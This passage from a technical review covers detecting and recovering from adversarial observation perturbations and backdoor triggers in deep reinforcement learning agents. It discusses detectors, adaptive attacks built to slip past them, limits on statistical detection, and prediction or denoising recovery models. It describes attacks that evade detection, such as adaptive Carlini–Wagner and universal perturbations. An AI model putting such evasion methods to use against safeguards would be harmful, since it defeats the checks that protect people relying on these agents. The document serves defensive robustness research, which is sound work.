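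Averaging the score over the last 20 steps improved detection of these persistent disturbances, raising the AUROC by 0.04 at medium severity. It would suit a detect-and-recover defence less well, especially against an attacker who picks a few critical moments. An isolated altered observation contributes only a twentieth of its score to the average, so the detector may miss it. If the score is high enough to trigger the alarm anyway, it stays in the average for another 19 steps and may cause false alarms on clean observations.

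### Testing the shape of the policy's loss

The fourth kind of detector needs no history. *Detecting Adversarial Directions in Deep Reinforcement Learning to Make Robust Decisions* (Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen, 2023) looks for traces of the search that produced an altered observation.

Let $a^*$ be the action the policy prefers for the observation $o$ that arrives. Keeping $a^*$ fixed, the loss at any nearby observation $x$ is $\ell(x) = -\log \pi(a^* \mid x)$, which is low where the policy strongly favours $a^*$. The detector takes a small step $\eta$ from $o$, in a direction given by the signs of the gradient, and computes

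$$C(o) = \ell(o+\eta) - \bigl[\ell(o) + \nabla \ell(o)\cdot\eta\bigr]$$

The part in brackets is what the loss would be if it changed linearly. The difference therefore measures how much the loss curves, and a strongly negative $C(o)$ means it curves downwards. This is the "local quadratic approximation" in their description of the method.

The argument for why this reveals an attack goes as follows. An attacker searches near the true observation for a point where the policy favours the wrong action, while paying a penalty $D(x)$ for moving away from the truth. If the search succeeds, the wrong action becomes $a^*$, so the attacker has been minimising $\ell(x) + D(x)$. At a local minimum, this sum cannot curve downwards in any direction. If $D$ curves upwards by at most $c$, then $\ell$ can curve downwards by at most $c$:

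$$\lambda_{\min}\bigl(\nabla^2 \ell(o)\bigr) \ge -c$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the curvature in the most downward-curving direction. A clean observation has no such limit, because training adjusts the weights of the network and not the observation. Real attacks don't always reach a local minimum, so the argument is a guide rather than a guarantee. In the experiments, though, $C$ was generally negative for clean frames and clearly larger for altered ones.

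To set the threshold, Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen record the mean and standard deviation of $C$ during a clean run, then flag observations whose $C$ is too many standard deviations from that mean. Each check takes one gradient calculation and two evaluations of the policy. The detector doesn't need examples of attacks.

Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen tested their detector on agents playing seven Atari games, with the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate. It caught at least 99.4% of altered frames in every game against the simplest attack, which changes the image in a single gradient step. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest alteration that changes the action, was harder to detect. They then modified this attack to keep $C$ low as well, making it adaptive.

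| Game | Carlini–Wagner attack: detected | Adaptive version: detected |
|---|---|---|
| RiverRaid | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| RoadRunner | 98.8% | 84.9% |
| Alien | 94.5% | 44.5% |
| Seaquest | 72.3% | 38.1% |
| Boxing | 85.6% | 71.0% |
| Pong | 85.0% | 71.2% |
| Robotank | 71.3% | 65.7% |

The average detection rate fell from about 86% to 63% against the adaptive attacker. Alterations that were harder to detect were also less likely to change the agent's action, and Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen considered only versions of the attack that kept at least 90% of its effect. They also tested an older detector designed for image classifiers, using an attack that earlier researchers had used to break it. That detector caught at most 1.6% of altered frames, barely above its 1% false-alarm rate.

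A detection rate of 71% in Pong may not be enough. If misses were independent, an attacker who needed to alter two consecutive frames would get both past the detector about 8% of the time, and a game of Pong offers many chances to try. These figures are from 2023, and a better search could lower the detection rates. The theory also covers only alterations that come from a local search, so it doesn't predict an unusual $C$ if the attacker shows a genuine frame from another moment of the game.

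### Testing whole transitions

A transition test can catch a genuine frame from the wrong moment. Majadas and colleagues built such a test without training a model of the environment. They ran each trained agent without attacks, collected about 25,000 transitions and recorded each one as a list of numbers giving the state, action, next state and reward. They then grouped the transitions into up to 1,024 clusters and stored each cluster's centre and radius. The radius is the average distance of the cluster's members from its centre. The test flags a new transition if its distance from the nearest centre exceeds that cluster's radius.

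They tried this on a grid world, cart-pole, mountain car (an underpowered car that must rock its way up a hill) and acrobot (a two-link arm that must swing upwards). The attackers either attacked at every step or chose when to attack by the preference gap, by high action value, or by a learned rule that balanced damage against the number of attacks. The experiments used two settings of the learned rule, one of which gave more weight to damage, making five attacks in total. The table shows the range of accuracy over these five attacks, with 1,024 clusters.

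| Task | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 84% | 100% |
| Cart-pole | 69% | 86% |
| Mountain car | 61% | 80% |
| Acrobot | 83% | 100% |

The grid world is an easy case because it has so few distinct transitions that 1,024 clusters can store every one exactly, which makes the detector a lookup table. In cart-pole, the alterations were large, moving the cart's reported position by up to 0.45 units, almost a fifth of the distance from the centre to where the episode ends. In mountain car, no number changed by more than 0.025, and the altered transitions were harder to tell from normal ones. These accuracies would not necessarily hold against an attacker with a tighter budget.

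The threshold is also questionable. Unless all members of a cluster are equally far from its centre, some are further away than average, so the detector would flag some of the clean transitions it learned from. Majadas and colleagues chose the radius because it can be calculated before deployment, without waiting for attacks. When they varied the threshold instead, again with 1,024 clusters, the AUROC was above 0.8 for every attack in the grid world and cart-pole but lower for some attacks in the other two tasks.

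Majadas and colleagues also found a cause of false alarms that would matter in a detect-and-recover loop. The learned attack could push the agent into an unfamiliar part of the environment and then stop. The observations were accurate from then on, but the detector flagged them because the agent had never produced such transitions during normal running. The researchers suggest having the agent explore more during training to collect more varied experience. In their experiment, the agent stopped at the first flag. If an agent instead continued on recovered values, the detector might also reject a clean observation because it was compared with an inaccurate stored one.

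### Detecting backdoor triggers

Some recent work on step-by-step detection concerns backdoors, a related kind of attack. A backdoor attacker interferes before the agent is deployed, so that the policy behaves normally until a trigger appears and then acts badly. The observation attacks discussed so far need no such preparation, because they exploit weaknesses that an ordinary policy already has. They usually require the attacker to compute a new perturbation for each observation, whereas a backdoor trigger can be the same small patch of pixels every time.

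A trigger does not have to alter the observation. In a two-player game, it can be a sequence of moves by the opponent. The agent observes those moves correctly, so recovering the true observation would not remove the trigger. Detect-and-recover methods can only work against triggers that an attacker adds to the observation, such as a patch.

In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) detect both types by checking combinations of observation and action. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, to 20,000 episodes of normal play. The uncertainty is high for behaviour unlike anything in those episodes. The model works on complete episodes, but a detector has to respond before the episode ends. So they join the history so far to the endings of many stored episodes, calculate the uncertainty at the current step in each resulting episode, and average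 the middle half of the results.

Detection at single steps was far from reliable, even for planted triggers. The detector's average AUROC was 0.856 for pixel triggers in three Atari games and 0.859 for opponents' moves in four two-player games. Against a newer pixel-trigger attack, it caught 75% of affected steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, with false-alarm rates of about 10%. At that rate, around 100 of every 1,000 clean steps would be replaced needlessly, ten times as many as at the setting Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen used.

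Guo and Huang also tested adaptive attackers in two of the two-player games. These attackers tried to plant bad actions that the model would classify as normal. When they interfered with training at low rates, the agent did not learn the backdoor. At higher rates it did, but it then played worse without the trigger, and the model's uncertainty rose when the trigger appeared.

*Plan2Cleanse* (2026) instead looks for the trigger, using planning to search for sequences of opponent moves that make the agent's return collapse. It then steers the agent away from those sequences during play, without retraining it. The method depends on a reusable trigger, and an attacker who computes a new perturbation at every step leaves no such sequence to find in advance.

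### When no test can work

Better detectors can help only if attacks change the statistics of the observations. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) makes this limit explicit. A detector has access to the agent's observations and actions but not to the true state, so it must determine whether the sequence of observations has the same probability distribution as in normal operation.

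A detector can test three things: whether each observation is a possible state, whether the next observation follows the last observation and action with the right probabilities, and whether older observations help predict the next one even when the last observation and action are known. If the sequence passes all three tests with unlimited data, the detector has nothing left to test, even though the true state and the rewards may be quite different from what the agent believes.

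A standard result in statistics puts a number on the limit. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of whole histories without an attack and $P_1$ the distribution with one. For any test that uses only these histories,

$$\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate} \le D_{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

where $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. If the distance is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, no test can detect more than 11% of attacks. If the distance is zero, the detector flags attacked histories exactly as often as clean ones, so its flags carry no information.

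Common attacks are far from this limit. Franzmeyer and colleagues found that simple detectors that used a model of the environment caught existing attacks with high probability in several simulated tasks. People could recognise the attacks too, for example because the cart appeared to jump sideways. Franzmeyer and colleagues also proved that some environments don't permit an attack that is both harmful and statistically undetectable. An attack budget also constrains the attacker. If every number must stay close to its true value, the attacker cannot keep showing an upright pole after the real one has fallen.

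In experiments by Franzmeyer and colleagues, even attacks that only approximately followed the environment's dynamics were much harder to detect. A detector with limited data may miss a small departure from the true dynamics. They conclude that real systems need at least one source of information that the attacker cannot change. The agent's reward may not be such a source, because an agent that calculates its reward from altered observations would get a false one.

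Rani (2023), in *Secure Reinforcement Learning And The Detection Of Man-In-The-Middle Attacks*, studies how much an agent must know to catch an attacker who imitates the environment imperfectly. The attacker has learned a model of the environment and replaces the agent's observations with the model's output. The agent has no such model, only estimates of its action values, $\hat Q$, and of the state values derived from them, $\hat V$. For each pair of state and action, the detector averages

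$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \hat V(s')$$

over all the times the pair has occurred, where $r$ is the reward and $s'$ the next observed state. With accurate values and genuine observations, this average approaches zero. Let $\kappa$ be the largest error in the agent's action values. In the long run, every average stays within $(1+\gamma)\kappa$ of zero if there is no attack, while under attack at least one is as large as $\Phi\Delta - (1+\gamma)\kappa$. The two ranges don't overlap if

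$$\Phi\,\Delta > 2(1+\gamma)\,\kappa$$

Rani calls this the informational advantage condition. $\Delta$ measures the error in the attacker's model, and $\Phi$ is $\gamma$ times the standard deviation of the states' optimal values. The better the attacker knows the environment, the more accurate the agent's action values must be. For example, if $\gamma = 0.99$, the standard deviation is 10 and $\Delta = 0.1$, the action values must be accurate to within about 0.25. If the attacker's model is ten times better, they must be accurate to within about 0.025. If the attacker's model is perfect, $\Delta$ is zero and no accuracy is enough, which agrees with the general limit.

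Rani proves that the condition is necessary and sufficient for this algorithm to guarantee detection without false alarms, but another test might succeed where this algorithm fails. The measure $\Delta$ is also strict. It is the second-smallest singular value of the matrix of errors in the attacker's transition probabilities, so it is zero if the attacker is wrong about only one state-action pair in an environment with three or more states. In that case the theorem does not guarantee detection, even though the agent might notice the error in practice.

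The guarantee also applies only as the number of observations grows without limit. It doesn't limit how long the detector can take to find the attack, and the agent has to keep choosing actions in the meantime.

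## Computing a replacement for the attacked observation

Once the detector flags an observation, the agent needs a replacement before it can act. The recovery model can discard the flagged observation and predict the true one from the past (prediction), or try to remove the alteration from the flagged observation (denoising). Most recovery models of either type are neural networks, though Villanueva and colleagues use nearest-neighbour matching.

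### Prediction and denoising

Let $h_{t-1}$ stand for the past observations and actions that the recovery model uses. Then

$$\text{prediction: } \hat s_t = G(h_{t-1}), \qquad \text{denoising: } \hat s_t = D(o_t, h_{t-1})$$

The current alteration can't affect a prediction, because the prediction is computed without $o_t$. But the prediction also contains no new information about the environment, so it can drift further from the true state during a run of attacks. A denoiser takes the altered observation as input and still gets some information about the current state, because a tight budget keeps that observation close to the true one. However, the denoiser's output usually retains part of the alteration.

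In the earlier cart-pole example, the true angle was 0.0235, the attacker showed −0.0265 and the model predicted 0.0245. A simple denoiser could take a weighted average, with a weight of 0.8 on the prediction and 0.2 on the flagged observation. It would return 0.0143, which has the correct sign but about nine times the prediction's error.

A long run changes the comparison. Suppose each prediction starts from the previous replacement and adds 0.001 to its error, and the attacker always shifts the angle by 0.05 in the same direction as that error. With prediction alone, the error reaches 0.025 after 25 steps and 0.1 after 100. The averaging denoiser's error follows

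$$e_t = 0.8\,(e_{t-1} + 0.001) + 0.2 \times 0.05$$

which rises to about 0.054 and stays there. Prediction is therefore better for roughly the first 50 steps and worse after that. The denoiser's final error is slightly larger than the alteration itself, so against a steady attack its only advantage is that the error stops growing.

If the attack budget $\epsilon$ is known, a recovery model could also use the flagged observation to bound its prediction. Each number in the true observation lies within $\epsilon$ of the corresponding number in the flagged one, so moving a predicted number from outside that range to the nearest value inside it always reduces the error.

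### Visual foresight

The 2017 visual-foresight defence of Lin and colleagues uses prediction. A network takes the last $m$ frames and actions and estimates the current frame:

$$\hat s_t = G(o_{t-m},\dots,o_{t-1},\,a_{t-m},\dots,a_{t-1})$$

The detector flags the frame that arrives if the policy's action probabilities for it are too far from those for the predicted frame:

$$\sum_a \bigl|\pi(a \mid \hat s_t) - \pi(a \mid o_t)\bigr| > H$$

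For example, if the policy gives "up" a 90% probability and "down" 10% on the predicted frame, but 20% and 80% on the arriving one, the absolute differences sum to 1.4 out of a possible 2. The same prediction is used both to test the arriving frame and to replace it if it is rejected, so a poor prediction can make the detector reject a good frame and then take that frame's place.

The network compresses the past frames, combines the result with the actions and decodes it into an image. To train it, Lin and colleagues recorded a million frames per game from trained agents that took a random action 30% of the time. The network learned to predict one step ahead, then three, then five.

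The experiments used DQN agents playing Pong, Seaquest, Freeway, Chopper Command and Ms. Pac-Man. The attacks were the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (which takes several smaller steps) and the Carlini–Wagner attack. None could change a pixel by more than 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image.

For the detection test, the attacker altered each frame with a probability of 50%, and only alterations that changed the agent's action counted as attacks. Visual foresight compared favourably with three detectors designed for single images. One was an autoencoder with almost the same architecture and the same amount of training data as the frame predictor, but without the actions. Its weaker results suggest that the history of frames and actions helped detection, and not just the large network.

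Lin and colleagues also attacked up to 200 consecutive frames in three of the games. The distance between the two sets of action probabilities rose and fell with the attacks, so the detector could still identify altered frames late in a run.

The reward experiments varied the share of attacked steps from none to all and averaged five trials at each setting. Defended agents kept good scores even when the attacker altered a large share of the frames. Agents that instead took a random action whenever the detector flagged an attack did not, so the predicted frames helped beyond detection alone.

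Lin and colleagues also saved the predictor at six points in its training, from 40,000 to 640,000 updates, and used each version to defend an agent in Pong. Detection improved as the predictor became more accurate. They therefore expected the method to suit games and controlled settings such as indoor robotics, where a network can learn to predict the next frame well. The next frame is much less certain outdoors.

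The result for 200 attacked frames is weaker evidence about error accumulation than it may seem, because the predictor's inputs are the frames it receives, altered or not, rather than its own earlier outputs. Under this attack budget, each received frame is within 0.003 of the truth, whether the attack has lasted five frames or 200. An error in one prediction can affect the next only by changing the agent's action, and the predictor then receives nearly accurate frames of the result. With a much larger budget, the received frames would no longer be safe to predict from, and the defence might have to rely on its own replacements, which this experiment didn't test.

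### Attacks that survive the prediction

Lin and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attacker, but they considered two strategies one might use. The attacker could start altering frames $m$ steps early to mislead the predictor, though they thought the extra altered frames would make the attack easier to detect. The attacker could also look for alterations that make the predictor output a frame that fools the policy. As far as they knew, no existing predictor would produce such a frame.

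Tekgul and Marchal (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, rebuilt visual foresight and found that an attacker may not need to adapt to it. They used universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that the attacker adds to one frame after another. They wanted a fast attack because an attacker has only about 16 milliseconds between frames in an Atari game, and adding a stored pattern takes about 0.03 milliseconds.

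The table compares four versions of the attack by DQN agents' average scores over ten episodes, with a budget of 0.01. UAP-S uses a different pattern for each of the four frames in the policy's input, while UAP-O uses the same pattern for all four. OSFW computes a new pattern near the start of each episode, while OSFW(U) computes one from a recorded episode and reuses it.

| Attack | Pong, undefended | Pong, visual foresight | Freeway, undefended | Freeway, visual foresight |
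|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 21.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 |
| FGSM | −21.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 32.6 |
| UAP-S | −21.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 22.9 |
| UAP-O | −19.8 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| OSFW | −20.0 | −19.7 | 2.0 | 24.1 |
| OSFW(U) | −21.0 | −21.0 | 0.5 | 20.9 |

Visual foresight restored the full Pong score against FGSM, which computes a new alteration for every input. It did not help in Pong against OSFW or OSFW(U). In Freeway it recovered most of the score at this budget, but at 0.02 the score dropped to 1.1 under OSFW and 4.4 under OSFW(U).

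Tekgul and Marchal note that the defence depends on the predictor's accuracy and the detector's threshold. Another explanation seems plausible. If every past frame contains the same pattern, the predictor may copy it into the predicted frame, as it would any other fixed part of the picture. The policy would then make the same mistake on both frames, and the detector would find no difference. If this happened, the fixed patterns fooled the predictor in the way Lin and colleagues thought unlikely, even though nobody designed the patterns to do so.

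Zhang and colleagues' hardened policy did better at the small budget and worse at the larger one. In Pong, it scored 21 against all five attacks at a budget of 0.01, but between −14.6 and −21 at 0.02. Visual foresight still scored 21 against FGSM at 0.02.

Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, attacked four world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment will respond to actions. An encoder compresses the image into a list of numbers, and a predictor computes the next list from that list and the action. The models were built for planning and training, but a recovery model with the same structure could fail in the same ways.

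One of their attacks, state hallucination, makes small changes to an image so that the encoder's output resembles its output for some other state. The predictor then starts from the wrong state. Another, the dynamic shift attack, makes the predictor respond as if the agent had taken a different action. In a detect-and-recover defence, the recovery model could then predict that the cart moved right when the agent pushed it left.

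State hallucination affected all four models and dynamic shift affected three. In one test, the researchers gave r2Dreamer two sequences of actions, one suited to the true state and one to the attacker's false state. The attacked model scored the sequence for the false state higher in 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the task. The attack budget was about 0.063, roughly 20 times that of the visual-foresight experiments, and the attacker knew the model's weights.

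Retraining the encoder to give the same output for clean and altered images reduced these rates to between 7% and 15%. Training the predictor on altered data instead brought little or no improvement and lowered performance when there was no attack. Rathbun and colleagues prove that a better predictor can't be enough. If the encoder gives the same output for images of two different states, the predictor must return the same answer for both. If the two states should lead to different outcomes, at least one answer is wrong. By the same argument, a recovery model that predicts from altered past frames needs an encoder that isn't easily fooled.

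### A recurrent denoiser

Xiong, Eappen and colleagues built the best-documented early denoising defence, described in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*. Their detector and recovery model are both recurrent variational autoencoders. A recurrent network keeps a running memory of the sequence so far. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, a variational autoencoder compresses its input into a random code, drawn from a distribution that it computes for that input.

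The detector learns to reproduce clean sequences of observations. If $o'_t$ is its reconstruction of $o_t$, it flags the observation when any single number differs by more than a threshold:

$$\max_i \bigl|o_{t,i} - o'_{t,i}\bigr| > C$$

Xiong and colleagues chose $C$ to bring the share of missed attacks close to zero, and only then tried to limit false alarms.

The denoiser has the same structure, but it receives altered observations and learns to output the clean ones. With $c_t$ as the random code, training maximises

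$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(s_t \mid c_t)\bigr] - D_{KL}\bigl(q(c_t \mid o_t)\,\|\,\text{prior}\bigr)$$

where both distributions also depend on the running memory. The expectation rewards codes from which the network can rebuild the true observation. The KL divergence penalises codes that stray from a reference distribution. A further optional penalty applies if the agent would act differently on the cleaned versions of an altered and an unaltered observation.

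To get training data without running a robot under attack, they recorded 10,000 clean sequences of 1,000 observations for each of the three simpler robots and 20,000 for each of the other two. They then computed an alteration for each recorded observation. The robots in these recordings always move normally, so if an attack has already made a robot stumble, the denoiser may have to clean observations unlike any in its training data.

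Xiong and colleagues ran tests on five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, from Hopper, with 11 numbers in each observation, to Humanoid, with 376. For each robot, they defended two agents, one trained with TD3 and one with PPO. The attacker acted when the estimated value was low and could change each number by no more than a set limit, which ranged from 0.075 to 0.15 across the tests.

They used four attacks. The opposite attack moves the agent's action as far as possible from its normal choice. The Q-function attack minimises the estimated value of the action. The optimal attack uses an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. In the enchanting attack, a planner searches for harmful actions, and the attacker alters the observations to make the agent take them. They trained the denoiser only on the opposite and Q-function attacks, and used the other two to test whether it could handle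 unfamiliar alterations.

For the Hopper agent trained with TD3, the opposite attack reduced the return to 390, and the defence raised it to 2,219, or 62% of the clean return. The next table shows the results for all ten agents, with the figures under attack averaged over the four attacks. The averages for the undefended agents are calculated from the individual scores. The last column gives the average for ATLA, which has one policy per robot, trained against a learned attacker.

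| Agent | No attack, undefended | No attack, defended | Under attack, undefended | Under attack, defended | Under attack, ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 3607 | 3506 | 812 | 2912 | 2192 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3206 | 3201 | 359 | 3001 | 2192 |
| Walker2d, TD3 | 4719 | 4712 | 545 | 4411 | 1988 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4007 | 3980 | 1324 | 2414 | 1988 |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 9790 | 8935 | 1548 | 8607 | 5104 |
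| HalfCheetah, PPO | 8069 | 7634 | 961 | 4644 | 5104 |
| Ant, TD3 | 5805 | 5804 | 47 | 3298 | 4310 |
| Ant, PPO | 5698 | 5538 | 62 | 4129 | 4310 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 5531 | 5438 | 473 | 4786 | 3311 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4568 | 4429 | 437 | 2999 | 3311 |

The defended agents kept 91% to 100% of their clean return, and their average return under attack was higher than ATLA's in 6 of 10 cases. Their lowest return under any of the four attacks was higher than ATLA's in 5 of 10. Four of the six wins on average return came from TD3 agents, and the other two came from five comparisons with PPO agents. The TD3 agents also had higher clean returns than the PPO agents on every robot, so some of the advantage may come from starting with a better policy.

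The detector missed at most 8% of attacks and raised false alarms on at most 5% of clean observations. The denoiser's average error per number was between 0.018 and 0.057, or roughly 15% to 51% of the budget. These errors should usually do less harm than an attack of the same size, because they aren't chosen to do damage. Tekgul and Marchal found that random noise barely reduced Atari scores at budgets where deliberate alterations ruined them.

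Xiong and colleagues also derive a limit on the lost return from the size of the recovery error. It starts from the bound on the robustness gap. Suppose the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and a change of one unit in the observation moves the mean action by at most $L$. A simplified version of their result is then

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\alpha L}{2\sigma}\,\max \lVert \hat s - s \rVert_2$$

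Halving the largest recovery error halves the limit, but the limit is at least as loose as the bound it comes from. The proof also treats the denoiser as a function of the current observation alone, although the real denoiser has a memory, so the proof doesn't describe how errors develop during a run of attacks.

### How strong was the adaptive test?

Xiong and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who attacks the denoiser and the policy as one combined network while trying to fool the detector. Compared with the corresponding attacks by someone unaware of the defence, the adaptive attacks lowered the return by at most 28%, for the Ant agent trained with TD3 under the opposite attack. The return was higher in 23 of the 40 combinations of agent and attack, by as much as 63%.

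These increases suggest that the test was weak. An attacker who knows about the defence can ignore that knowledge and use the original attack, so the best adaptive attack can't do less damage than the original. Xiong and colleagues attribute the increases to the difficulty of fooling two networks at once and to the random codes, which give the same altered observation a slightly different replacement each time. But an attacker can deal with the randomness by averaging over many random codes while searching for an alteration, and the formulas Xiong and colleagues published don't include this averaging.

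The main text and the appendix also describe the attack differently. In the main text, the attacker aims to keep the detector's reconstruction close to the altered observation, which is the correct aim for avoiding a flag. In the appendix formulas, the attacker instead maximises the distance between the reconstruction and the true observation. Since the altered observation is never more than $\epsilon$ from the true one, a reconstruction far from the true observation is also far from the altered one, and the detector would fire. The formulas may be misprinted, but if the experiments followed them as printed, the attacker was making detection easier.

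A fairer estimate uses the more harmful of the adaptive and non-adaptive versions of each attack. The defended returns then fall by an average of 6.5% across the 40 combinations, and the defence still beats ATLA in the same six cases. A better adaptive attack could lower the returns further, so these figures are best taken as an optimistic estimate of how the defence would perform against an informed attacker.

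### Cleaning inside the network

A denoiser can clean the signals inside the policy network instead of outputting a clean image, as in *BARReL* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022). The network learns an attention map that gives high values to the parts of a frame that matter for the decision. Multiplying the network's internal signals by this map suppresses the alteration in the rest of the frame. Any alteration to the important parts remains, and the map itself is computed from the attacked frame.

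They tested this on three Atari games with a budget of 0.05, against an attacker unaware of the defence. Cleaning restored the agent's original action in 36% of cases in Breakout, 22% in Ms. Pac-Man and 3% in Space Invaders. In Breakout, with every frame under attack, cleaning raised the average score from 1.5 to 6.3, compared with 97 without an attack. About two thirds of the wrong actions remained, which was still enough to lose the game.

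Later denoisers use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data in many small steps. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* states that diffusion-based defences resist alterations even under large budgets, which is one reason its attack replaces whole images.

### Recovering from backdoor triggers

*Recover Triggered States* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2023) uses prediction to defend against backdoors. A network $T$ predicts the next state from the last state and action, and the detector flags an observation too far from this prediction. If the agent acts on the prediction instead of the observation, it never receives the trigger. Training used only 50,000 recorded transitions.

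They were concerned that a policy can respond very differently to two almost identical states, so an accurate prediction might still lead to a bad action. They therefore trained the network to minimise

$$\lVert s_t - T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\rVert_2 + \lVert a_t - \pi(T(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}))\rVert_2$$

where the added action term measures how far the agent's action on the predicted state is from its action on the true one. For comparison, they also trained a network without this term. The tests used Hopper agents from two stages of training, after 500,000 and 800,000 steps. The attacker showed the trigger at one step in every 20, or at two consecutive steps in every 20.

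| Attack and defence | Agent after 500,000 steps | Agent after 800,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1523 | 2994 |
| One step, undefended | 1247 | 998 |
| One step, state prediction only | 1526 | 2214 |
| One step, with action term | 1516 | 3113 |
| Two steps, undefended | 112 | 64 |
| Two steps, state prediction only | 113 | 679 |
| Two steps, with action term | 1341 | 3085 |

Training only for accurate states protected the younger agent from isolated triggers but gave almost no protection against two in a row. After adding the action term, both agents kept most or all of their clean return.

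The more protective network predicted states less accurately. For the younger agent, the average distance between the predicted and true states was 0.31 with the action term and 0.17 without it, while the distance between the resulting actions was 0.08 with the term and 0.35 without it. A smaller recovery error therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller loss of reward, because the loss also depends on whether the error lies in a direction that changes what the agent does.

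Chen and colleagues attribute the failure under attacks on two consecutive steps to compounding errors. The second prediction starts from the first, and the agent has just acted on an imperfect state. Their experiment doesn't separate the extra prediction error from the effect of two imperfect actions in a row. It also covers only one robot and attacks on at most two consecutive steps.

### What each recovery model conditions on

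The recovery models differ in how an error at one step can reach the next. When a model uses raw observations, its input includes the attacker's changes, but under a tight attack budget those observations stay close to the true ones. A model that uses its own past outputs avoids those changes as long as the detector catches them, but its own errors carry over into later predictions.

| Recovery model | Uses the flagged observation | Past values it uses | What happens during a run of attacks |
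|---|---|---|---|
| Frame predictor (Lin and colleagues) | No | The last $m$ raw frames and actions | After $m$ steps, all its input frames are altered, but its own outputs never become inputs |
| Recurrent denoiser (Xiong and colleagues) | Yes | All raw observations so far, and its own earlier codes, through running memories | Altered observations influence the memories, while each new observation still gives information about the present |
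| Attention map (Bykovets and colleagues) | Yes | The raw frames in the policy's four-frame input | After four steps, the whole input is altered, but older frames have no effect |
| Dynamics model (Chen and colleagues) | No | The last transition: one state and one action | The last state is the model's own output, so each prediction starts from the previous one |

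## An experiment in which recovery errors accumulated

The nearest-neighbour defence that Villanueva and colleagues published in 2022 bases each replacement on the previous one during a run of attacks, as the dynamics model of Chen and colleagues does. Villanueva and colleagues tested their detectors once with every flagged observation corrected perfectly and once with the defence's own replacements. In cart-pole, detectors that were almost perfect with perfect corrections gave no protection against one of the attacks when the defence used its own replacements.

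### The agents and the record of normal running

The agents performed four small tasks: cart-pole, mountain car, acrobot and taxi. In taxi, a driver on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger and takes them to a destination. Cart-pole episodes stopped after 200 steps, as in the older version of the task that Gymnasium documents, so the maximum score was 200 instead of the newer version's 500.

These agents used tabular Q-learning instead of neural networks. This method divides the range of each number in the observation into bins and learns an action value for each combination of bins. In cart-pole, the bins for the pole's angle were about 1 degree wide. An error in an observation doesn't affect the action if every number stays in its bin, but the action can change abruptly if one number crosses into the next bin.

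Villanueva and colleagues ran each trained agent for 500 episodes without attacks and stored every transition, including the reward. The agents took a random action 10% of the time so that the data also covered states slightly off their usual path.

### Density detection and nearest-neighbour recovery

The detector estimates how densely the stored transitions lie around each new one. Its threshold is the lowest density at any stored transition, so it flags only new transitions that are more isolated than every stored one. The detector needs no examples of attacks and never flags the transitions it learned from, but one very unusual stored transition can set the threshold so low that it misses attacks.

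The study compared eight detectors. DBSCAN, named after a clustering algorithm, counts the stored transitions within a fixed radius. KNN-Hyper also uses a fixed radius and gives nearly the same results, while KNN uses the distances to the $k$ nearest stored transitions. The Gaussian mixture fits several hundred or more bell-shaped distributions to the stored transitions. The other four are kernel density estimation, two versions of k-means clustering, and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around normal data instead of estimating density.

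All eight detectors share one recovery model. It searches the record for the $k$ transitions whose previous state, action and reward are closest to the current ones. The search ignores the next state, because the attacker may have changed it. The replacement is a weighted average of the next states $s'_i$ in those $k$ transitions:

$$\hat s' = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s'_i$$

A small invented example shows both parts at work. Suppose the observation is only the pole's angle, and the record holds three transitions, all with a push to the right:

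| Stored transition | Angle before | Angle after | Distance from a previous angle of 1.0° |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9° | 0.8° | 0.1 |
| B | 1.2° | 1.1° | 0.2 |
| C | 1.7° | 1.6° | 0.7 |

The pole leans 1.0°, the agent pushes right, and the true angle becomes 0.9°. The attacker shows 2.9°. With a radius of 0.5, the threshold is 1, the lowest count for any stored transition, because C has only itself within the radius. The pair (1.0°, 2.9°) has no stored transitions within the radius, so the detector flags it. The true pair (1.0°, 0.9°) has two, A and B, and would have passed.

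Villanueva and colleagues print the weights as $w_i = d_i / \sum_j d_j$, where $d_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th neighbour. In the example, the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and the replacement is 1.42°, an error of 0.52°. The least similar transition has the most influence, and an exact match would have none. Inverse-distance weights,

$$w_i = \frac{1/d_i}{\sum_j 1/d_j},$$

are about 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09. They give 0.96°, an error of only 0.06°. If the attacker strikes again at the next step, the recovery model has to start its search from 1.42° or 0.96°, when the pole is really at 0.9°.

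The printed formula may be a misprint, but even if it isn't, it probably didn't cause the failures in the experiment. Villanueva and colleagues tried eight values of $k$ from 1 to 50, reported the best result and found that the choice made little difference. With $k=1$, the two formulas agree because the single neighbour has a weight of 1.

### Damage without a defence

The attacker added random noise to the observations and scaled it to the range of each observed value. In cart-pole, the noise could shift the cart's position by up to 0.48 units and the pole's angle by up to 2.4 degrees. In taxi, the attacker moved the driver's reported position by one cell.

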